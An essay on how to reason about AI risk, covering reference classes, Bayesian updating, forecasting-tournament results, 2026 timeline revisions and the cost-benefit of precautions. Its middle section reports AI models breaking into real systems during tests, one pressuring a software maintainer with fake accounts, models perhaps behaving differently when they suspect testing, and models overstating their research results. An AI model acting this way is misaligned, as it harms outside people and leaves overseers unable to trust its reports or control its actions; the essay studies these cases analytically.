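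In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander objected to a popular argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. One failed warning shows only that warnings sometimes fail, which everyone already knew. It is just as easy to find cases where people worried too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander argued that to draw a conclusion about AI from the coffee example, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had.

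Alexander also pointed out that the strength of the evidence depends on how the example was found. If someone surveyed past warnings without favoring either kind and the coffee warning happened to come up, it would be slight evidence that warnings tend to be false. If they went looking for a warning that failed, it is almost no evidence, because they would have found one anyway. Alexander admitted that he had liked a similar argument from his own side, Stuart Russell's story of how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but not how often they are.

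The best reply to Alexander is that sceptics have hundreds of cases in mind and mention coffee only as a reminder of them. If a smoke alarm goes off every time someone makes toast, the people in the house are right to take less notice of it. Similarly, if nearly all predictions of mass death have failed, a listener who knows nothing else about a new one should give it a low credence. Alexander's objection doesn't refute this reasoning, which is a sound use of a base rate, but it does mean that sceptics have to count how many such predictions were made and how many failed.

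Even then, a poor record makes a new warning weak evidence of danger. It doesn't show that there is no danger, because a smoke alarm that is set off by toast also goes off in a fire.

### Choosing the class

Anyone counting past false alarms has to decide which cases are similar enough to include, and people who agree about AI can still disagree about this. Mueller treats the Cold War fear of nuclear war as a false alarm. Lewis, who shares his view of AI, says that nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever posed an existential threat. Lewis also lists a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and counts it as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure includes only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Someone else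 could reasonably count the 2019 forecast as a good warning.

The same history can also support different worries. In *We've been here before!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest uses the European Environment Agency's cases and the history of tobacco advertising to argue that AI companies are misleading the public to sell their products. A reader who accepts that comparison could conclude that executives are hiding a danger, or that they are exaggerating what their systems can do.

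An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Maya wants a starting estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity this century. She first lists 198 past warnings that some trend or invention would kill a large share of humanity, and finds that none came true. She shouldn't conclude that the chance is zero, because the same reasoning would rule out any future disaster on that scale. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds to the count one warning that came true and one that didn't, which gives 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

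Maya then tries a narrower class, made up of warnings people gave about a technology they were developing themselves. She finds 18, one of which proved as bad as the developers had feared. The same rule gives 2 in 20, or 10%, which is twenty times her first estimate. The second class looks more like AI, but it has so few cases that the estimate depends heavily on the rule, which would have given 5% even if none of the 18 had come true. The warnings may also have been about smaller harms than the one she is interested in.

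She can combine the classes instead of picking one. If she gives them equal weight, her starting estimate is 5.25%. Giving the first class 90% of the weight would lower this to 1.45%, which is still almost three times the estimate from that class alone.

Maya then updates her credence on specific evidence about AI using a likelihood ratio, as she does with a speaker's testimony. Suppose researchers build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and keeps finding ways around their attempts to correct it. Maya judges that this would be 20 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Her odds rise from 1 to 199 to 20 to 199, or about 9%. If researchers instead found a reliable way to check and correct such systems' goals, the ratio might be 1/20.

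| Likelihood ratio of the specific evidence | Starting from 0.5% | Starting from 5.25% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 (no specific evidence) | 0.5% | 5.25% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 9% | 53% | 69% |
| 200 | 50% | 92% | 96% |

When the evidence is weak, the answer depends mostly on the choice of reference class. A likelihood ratio of 2 leaves Maya at 1% or 18%, depending on her starting point. But a ratio of about 22 would move someone from the sceptical starting point to the worried one, and equally strong evidence in the other direction would do the reverse. Two people who disagree about Ehrlich can therefore make more progress by discussing what AI systems do than by adding cases to their lists.

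Maya must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she chose the second class because AI's own developers are worried, she has already used their worry and can't multiply by it as well. Likewise, a sceptic who chose the first class because talk of AI doom sounds like earlier panics can't cite the resemblance as further evidence that AI is safe.

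## How views change when evidence arrives

Maya worked out in advance how each discovery about AI would affect her credence. Anyone with a P(doom) can do the same, and their answers can reveal a mistake in their reasoning before anyone knows whether AI is dangerous.

### Expected changes must cancel out

A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, with each one weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If H is the claim, and she is about to learn whether an event E happens, then

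P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E happens) + P(not E) × P(H if E doesn't happen)

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a forecaster who gives AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to another question, which will be settled later, is yes. A yes would lower her estimate of the risk to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, the same as her current estimate.

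Suppose she said instead that a no would raise her credence to 29.7% but a yes would leave it at 25%. She would then expect her credence to be 28.8% on average, so it should already be 28.8% today.

The rule allows her to think she will probably become more worried. In the original example, the chance of that is 80%, but the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large. Many worried forecasters are in the reverse position, because a quiet year makes them slightly calmer and a disaster would make them much more worried. A forecaster whose credence has fallen slightly five years in a row may therefore have reasoned correctly each time.

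The rule also limits the chance a calm person can give to becoming much more worried. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average, even if the estimate would otherwise fall to zero.

### Alarm that people can see coming

Carlsmith applied this rule to the fear of AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. People often accept an argument for danger in the abstract but don't feel its force until they encounter a powerful system. Carlsmith argues that if they can predict they will be alarmed then, and think the alarm would be justified, their credence should reflect it now.

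Suppose Nina puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that within five years AI will do nearly all the research at the leading AI companies, and she says that if she saw this happen, she would put the risk at 20%. Her current estimate should then be at least 0.3 × 20% = 6%, so at least one of her three numbers is wrong.

Her brother Tom makes the opposite mistake. He puts the risk at 20%, but thinks there is a 95% chance that in five years AI will look like an ordinary technology and he will have lowered his estimate to 2%. Even if he became certain of catastrophe in the other 5% of cases, the average of his possible future estimates would be only 6.9%.

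This reasoning applies only to future credences that a person would regard as sound. If a man knows that four drinks will make him feel sure he can drive safely, that gives him no reason to feel sure of it now. If Nina expects to reach 20% only because everyone around her will be panicking, she can stay at 2%. She has to decide whether her estimate would rise because she had learned something or only because she was frightened.

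### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out what would change people's minds about AI risk. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in its 2022 tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalists whom it expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

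The participants had eight weeks to forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they tried to summarize each other's views.

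The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, just after OpenAI had released GPT-4. One explained that the response had exceeded their "(fairly high) expectations". This update follows the rule, because the forecaster had already allowed for the response they expected and moved only because it was stronger.

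The groups' views of the long run were much closer. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| Median probability of at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
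| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians.) Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly AI would gain power once it had these abilities. A sceptic who gives severe harm a 30% chance over a thousand years is not denying the risk.

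### Why they stayed apart

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the groups failed to converge because they misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics argued, for example, that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong within a few decades. The concerned group argued, for example, that alignment is an unsolved technical problem and that competition makes companies careless. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks.

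A better explanation is that the groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. These are different reference classes, and as Maya's example showed, people with very different starting points continue to disagree widely until the evidence is strong.

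The two groups can seem to move further apart even when they respond to evidence in the same way. Suppose an event occurs that both agree is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% moves to 0.36%, and a concerned participant who put it at 20% moves to 43%. Both have multiplied their odds by three, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to more than 42. Someone who judges open-mindedness by whether two people's percentages get closer will therefore sometimes conclude that both are biased when neither is.

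Good reasoners should also change their views very little when they hear an argument they have already taken into account, and most of these participants knew the main arguments. Learning that able people had considered the same arguments and disagreed should have moved them more. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once both fully know each other's credences. These participants could see each other's numbers and still disagreed, so they must have started from different assumptions or doubted each other's reasoning.

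One estimate is more than 150 times the other, so at most one can be close to what the evidence supports. But the failure to converge doesn't show which one. Scientists who work with their opponents to resolve a dispute also often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% of responses were that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that no one had, and 41% that it was complicated.

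### "If my colleagues changed their minds"

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned the best ones into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and what their credence in catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers then used the balancing rule to calculate the credence after a no, so the study can't show whether people follow the rule unaided. The researchers ranked the questions by how much each person could expect to learn from the answer.

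Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the one that ranked highest for each group was about people like themselves. For the concerned group, a question about explosive economic growth by 2070 ranked higher still. The sceptics' question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would give extinction by AI at least a 5% chance. The median sceptic thought this 5% likely, and would respond by raising their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. The median concerned participant thought this 20% likely, and would lower their own estimate to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all.

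Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw their peers as a source of information, although tribal loyalty could also explain this. If people whose judgment I trust change their minds, they have probably learned something important. It is sensible to worry more if my doctor is worried, for the same reason.

Saying you would change your mind if colleagues you trust changed theirs is unhelpful, because it leaves out what evidence would persuade them. If everyone in a group is waiting for the others to move, they may all fail to respond to a real danger. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Gus, gave a better answer when asked about alignment researchers changing their minds: "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind." The next step is to ask what the trusted colleagues would need to see, and then watch for that.

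Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers, has since put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). We can't compare this conditional figure directly with an estimate of the overall risk, but it makes him seem an unlikely candidate for halving his own estimate of that risk.

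### A test that both sides named

The question that most reduced disagreement between individual sceptics and concerned participants was about METR, a group then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could plan how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down when operating "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

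Even this question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The researchers illustrate this with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22%, which makes the expected gap between the two about 21.7 points, one point less than before. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap will grow. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less concerned.

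In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

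In a separate case, a Claude model attacked a real software project during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from October, says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

These incidents don't settle the question in the study. According to the companies and the institute, the models broke into systems, but they didn't copy themselves, build up resources and then resist being switched off. The question is also ambiguous, because "avoid being shut down" could mean renting space from several cloud companies at once or breaking into guarded data centers, which is much harder.

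The incidents are still evidence, but how strong they are as evidence depends on why the models attacked. A sceptic can point out that people made the mistakes. Someone had connected the models to the internet, and in the British test the institute had turned off the safeguards against hacking. If the models attacked only because they had misidentified the targets as imaginary, the incidents are stronger evidence of careless testing than of what the models would do to real people.

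The institute checked a version of this explanation by replaying its scenario and telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. This counts against the innocent explanation, at least for that model, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may not have treated the tester's statement as true. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is reassuring, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less because they were treating the scenario as a test.

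A sceptic who gave dangerous abilities a 1% chance in 2023 should therefore be somewhat more worried, though not as worried as if an evaluator had found all three abilities. Many concerned participants had half expected something like this and have less reason to change their views. A few had said in 2023 that a positive finding would slightly reassure them, since it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. They wrote this down three years earlier, so it sounds less like an excuse than it would if they had first said it afterwards.

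### The revisions of 2026

In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of LEAP, its expert panel, how much AI would affect society by 2040, and it repeated the question in April and May 2026. They answered on Nate Silver's ten-point scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, closing just over half the gap between the two groups.

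This doesn't mean they had become more afraid, because the scale measures impact, whether good or bad. Someone who now expects AI to cure most diseases would move up too, and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. One upward revision isn't a sign of bias either, but if the average rises in every survey for years, the panel will have been leaving out something it could have predicted. There is already a hint of this in the panel's forecast of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours, and METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

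The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has publicly revised its forecasts several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

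Less than three months later, they revised their views sharply. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his colleagues did, had previously given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

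If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, its builders have good reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with theirs but reached no firm conclusion. They also relied heavily on METR's estimate of the total acceleration, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, they have overreacted.

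The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. METR's report was one reason, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics impressed him more. Two years earlier, he had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so much couldn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Since then, models have done this in mathematics hundreds of times. Patel had said publicly which ability was missing, and he changed his forecast when models showed it. He still maintains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models can't learn well enough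 to take over all office work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that many such people are only catching up. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he asks, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" (Mowshowitz, 2026). By the balancing rule, anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' claims should have changed their view when the companies made them. The AI Futures Project can answer Mowshowitz by pointing to its published model, which shows that it expected something much smaller, but people who wrote nothing down have no such record. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

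Other evidence from the same autumn suggests a longer wait. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though the method wasn't new to them.

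Epoch's result is compatible with METR's, because AI can make human researchers much faster while still being poor at inventing methods alone. But the forecasts for 2027 depend on AI going from speeding up researchers to inventing methods alone within about a year. People who cite METR's report therefore need to explain Epoch's test as well, and those who cite the test need to explain how progress doubled.

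Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the second stage will come so soon. In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published on November 27 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives this more than 50%. They disagree mainly about how much AI research could speed up if AI improved but the supply of chips stayed the same.

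Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are closer than their reputations suggest. If Erdil's probability of such an explosion before 2029 is 20% and Kokotajlo's is 50%, its occurrence would favor Kokotajlo by a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and its absence would favor Erdil by 1.6. Neither result would prove that the forecaster who did worse had been biased.

### Signs of biased updating

The clearest sign of bias is treating every result as confirmation. Suppose a worried researcher hears that a new model has passed a safety test and replies that it must be hiding its intentions. If it had failed, she would have said that this proved it was dangerous. She is right that models can hide things, but the two results should move her estimate in opposite directions. Say she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, by hiding, and a safe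 one 95% of the time. A fail should raise her estimate to 50%, and a pass should lower it to about 17%. The possibility of hiding makes a pass weak evidence of safety, but a pass is evidence of danger only if dangerous models pass more often than safe ones.

Calm people also count opposite results as support for their view when they say that a break-in during a test shows the testing works, and that a test without one shows the model is safe. A person may take a result as evidence in a surprising direction, as long as the opposite result would move them the other way. In the 2023 study, ten participants thought explosive economic growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, because it would mean that AI had become very powerful. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, for instance because people would have learned to control such systems, and four saw no effect.

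Another sign of bias is that **the person names no result in advance**. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) does better in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which he said might have meant that by August models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours. He acknowledged that this hadn't happened.

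The named result also has to be something that could plausibly happen. Sceptics in the 2023 study said they would be much more worried if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they gave this only about a 0.2% chance. They were sincere, but they could expect to learn almost nothing by waiting for it. Someone who claims to be open-minded should be able to name at least one result that has a reasonable chance of happening in the next year or two, and say roughly how far it would change their view.

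People also change their standards after the fact. Someone who said in 2024 that AI couldn't make discoveries in mathematics may now say that it only proves things and doesn't ask deep questions. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued carefully for a version of this view. Patel largely accepts it, but replies that AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics without that ability. The new standard may be a good one, but the test for bias is whether the person would have accepted the old one if AI had failed to meet it. On the worried side, a forecaster whose date has passed may say that the date was never important, though she would have counted it as a success if it had been right. Lifland and Kokotajlo avoided this by grading their own scenario and publishing a figure that showed events moving more slowly than it had predicted.

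Finally, a person can **swing too much**. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed how to measure this by squaring each change in a person's credence and adding up the squares. If she updates correctly, the expected total can't exceed her starting credence times one minus that credence. If she starts at 10%, the limit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Someone who goes from 10% to 40% after a frightening report, back to 10% after a dull month, and then up and down once more has a total of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, four times the limit. Someone who updates correctly could reach that total through bad luck, but the chance is at most one in four.

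## Whether the degree of alarm fits the stakes

Suppose two neighbors agree that each of their houses has a 1 in 500 chance of catching fire this year. One installs a smoke alarm and buys insurance, while the other moves the family into a tent. Because they already agree on the probability, no amount of evidence about fires will settle which of them is overreacting.

People who argue about AI often confuse whether a risk is likely with whether a response to it is proportionate. Critics who show that extinction is unlikely and campaigners who show that the risk is real both still have to show whether a particular precaution is justified. That also depends on how much good the precaution would do and what its downsides are.

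### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of a loss multiplied by the amount of that loss it would avert. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this rule to AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, Jones points out, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

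Most precautions remove only part of a risk. Suppose one costs $5,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk from AI, however large that risk is.

| Credence in a catastrophe that kills everyone | Value of removing a tenth of the risk, per person | Worth $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | No |
| 1% | $10,000 | Yes |
| 20% | $200,000 | Yes |

The precaution breaks even at a credence of 0.5%, because $5,000 ÷ ($10 million × 0.1) = 0.005. People at 1% and 20% disagree twentyfold about the danger but should both support it. Someone at 0.1% should oppose it, even if she cares just as much about human life. (Nobody should take the $200,000 literally. The $10 million comes from what people will give up to avoid small risks, and they can't spend more than they have.)

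Jones's full model allows for limited budgets and diminishing returns to safety spending. In his main case, the danger arrives in ten years, spending can eliminate at most half the risk, and a year's national income would eliminate a quarter of it. If the risk is 1%, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then. The figure is 23.2% for a 2% risk and 8.3% for a 0.5% risk. For a 0.1% risk it is zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

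These results exclude the value of future generations, but they depend heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If spending were a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero even with a 1% risk. When he ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't name the right amount but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

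P(doom) alone is not enough to decide what to do. Someone who puts it at 50% but thinks no available policy would help has no reason to pay for one, while someone who puts it at 1% and knows of a cheap, effective safeguard has good reason to demand it.

### Where to set the alarm

How people respond to an ambiguous sign of danger depends on how well they can tell danger from safety and on their threshold, which is how much evidence they require before raising an alarm. **Signal detection theory** treats the two separately. Someone who raises many false alarms may be bad at recognizing danger, or may have deliberately set a low threshold.

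The best threshold is a likelihood ratio. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, give the standard formula, which in plain terms is to sound the alarm when the ratio exceeds

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here p is the probability of danger before the new evidence, and the harm of a miss is how much worse it is to ignore a real danger than to respond to it. If p is 1% and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 99 × 1/1,000, or about 0.1. Sounding the alarm is then right even if the evidence is almost ten times as likely when there is no danger. Such evidence lowers the credence from 1% to about 0.1%. A one-in-a-thousand chance of averting the larger loss is still just enough to justify responding, so this threshold is equivalent to the decision rule.

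An invented example shows why the two parts need separating. An inspector tests 10,000 AI systems, 100 of which are dangerous. Wrongly stopping a safe system costs $1 million, and letting a dangerous one through costs $1 billion. Her test scores each system. The scores for safe and dangerous systems each follow a bell curve, and the dangerous systems average two standard deviations higher.

| The inspector's policy | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems stopped | Total cost |
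|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 100 | 0 | $100 billion |
| Stop a system if its score is likelier for a dangerous one | 16 | 1,571 | $17.4 billion |
| Stop everything | 0 | 9,900 | $9.9 billion |
| Use the best threshold, about 0.1 | 1.6 | 5,565 | $7.1 billion |
| Use the best threshold with a better test (three standard deviations) | 1.2 | 2,307 | $3.5 billion |

With the best threshold, the inspector stops more than half of the safe systems. She makes over three times as many mistakes as she would if she stopped only the systems that were more likely dangerous than safe, so anyone who counted her mistakes would call her an alarmist. But she also cuts the total loss by more than half. A long record of false alarms therefore can't by itself show that people were too easily alarmed.

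A better test for dangerous AI systems reduces the risk of both allowing dangerous systems and restricting safe ones. People who worry about either mistake therefore have a reason to fund research on such tests.

### The smoke-detector principle and its limits

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses this reasoning to explain why healthy people feel so much needless fear. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), he gives the example of a noise in the grass that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. A healthy animal that runs at exactly that level of risk will be running from nothing 99 times out of 100. In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective* (2022), Nesse raises the harm from an attack to 100,000 calories, so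 that 999 panics in 1,000 are false alarms, and recalls that he didn't believe the result at first.

(The 99% applies only to the faintest noises worth running from. Louder noises come from lions more often, so the overall share of false alarms would be lower.)

The principle justifies running, but not believing there is a lion. Someone who runs at a 1% chance of a lion should still say, if asked, that it was probably the wind. The principle also applies only when the danger is uncertain, responding does little harm, and missing a real danger would do great harm. A smoke alarm that flooded the house whenever it went off would need a much higher threshold.

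When alarms recur, it can be better to require a stronger signal before reacting as danger becomes more common, which reverses the usual advice. Trimmer and colleagues modeled an animal that starves if it keeps fleeing. When predators are rare, it can run from a faint noise and eat later. But when they are common and likely to remain so, it should often wait for a stronger signal, because every escape uses up food reserves and it will face the same danger tomorrow. A government that halted AI projects at every warning might similarly run out of money and public patience while the danger remained. The usual advice still suits a single decision that changes everything afterwards, such as releasing an AI system that nobody could recall.

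Too much caution can also prevent people from finding out that they were wrong. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) describes foxes that dig up burrows containing either rabbits or badgers. A fox that meets several badgers early on sensibly stops digging, so it never learns that badgers are rare. In the paper's simulation, 11.1% of foxes in good territory ended up believing it was bad. Only 0.2% of those in bad territory ended up believing it was good, because foxes that were too optimistic kept digging and soon discovered their mistake.

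A country that bans a technology may be in the position of the frightened fox. But the badgers in this model injure foxes without killing them. If a single mistake with AI killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it. So the argument for learning by experience is strong for AI accidents that people can survive but weak for extinction.

Nesse also thinks modern people fear some dangers too little, such as fast driving and electrical wires, because these didn't exist while our fears were evolving. People with too little fear rarely ask for treatment, so doctors overlook them. Our evolutionary history is therefore no general reason to think that people fear a new technology too much.

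### Precautions that cost lives

The decision rule works only if it counts lost benefits as a downside of a precaution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that the benefits lost by delaying AI could be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to having risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette.

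In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years left. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

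But the 97% comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, and few precautions are permanent bans. Bostrom also models delays that give researchers time to reduce the risk, and finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose about 50 million lives on average. Reducing the 20% risk by 0.6 percentage points would save about as many, since 0.6% of 8.2 billion is 49 million. By this rough calculation, the dispute over a short pause depends mainly on whether it would make superintelligence even slightly safer.

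Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In an earlier paper, he showed that if future generations also count, very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding ahead "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Still, supporters of a delay should be able to say what losses it would cause, including deaths, and opponents should say how much risk they are accepting.

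### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Another objection is that multiplying probabilities by losses would justify almost anything. In Pascal's wager, even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs every earthly pleasure. If human extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction might seem to outweigh every other problem.

This is a good objection to arguments that place no limit on the loss, but the case for precautions against AI doesn't need such arguments. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1-in-30-million risk of extinction would be worth only 33 cents per person. In Jones's model, it is likewise best to spend nothing when the risk is 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks.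 They think the argument from future generations goes too far, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

Readers can test a campaigner's argument by counting only the people alive today. If the proposed precaution is still worthwhile, the argument doesn't depend on Pascal's wager. Otherwise, the campaigner needs to defend both the tiny probability and the value placed on people who don't yet exist. She also needs to explain why the precaution is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which is hard to judge when the probability is one in a billion.

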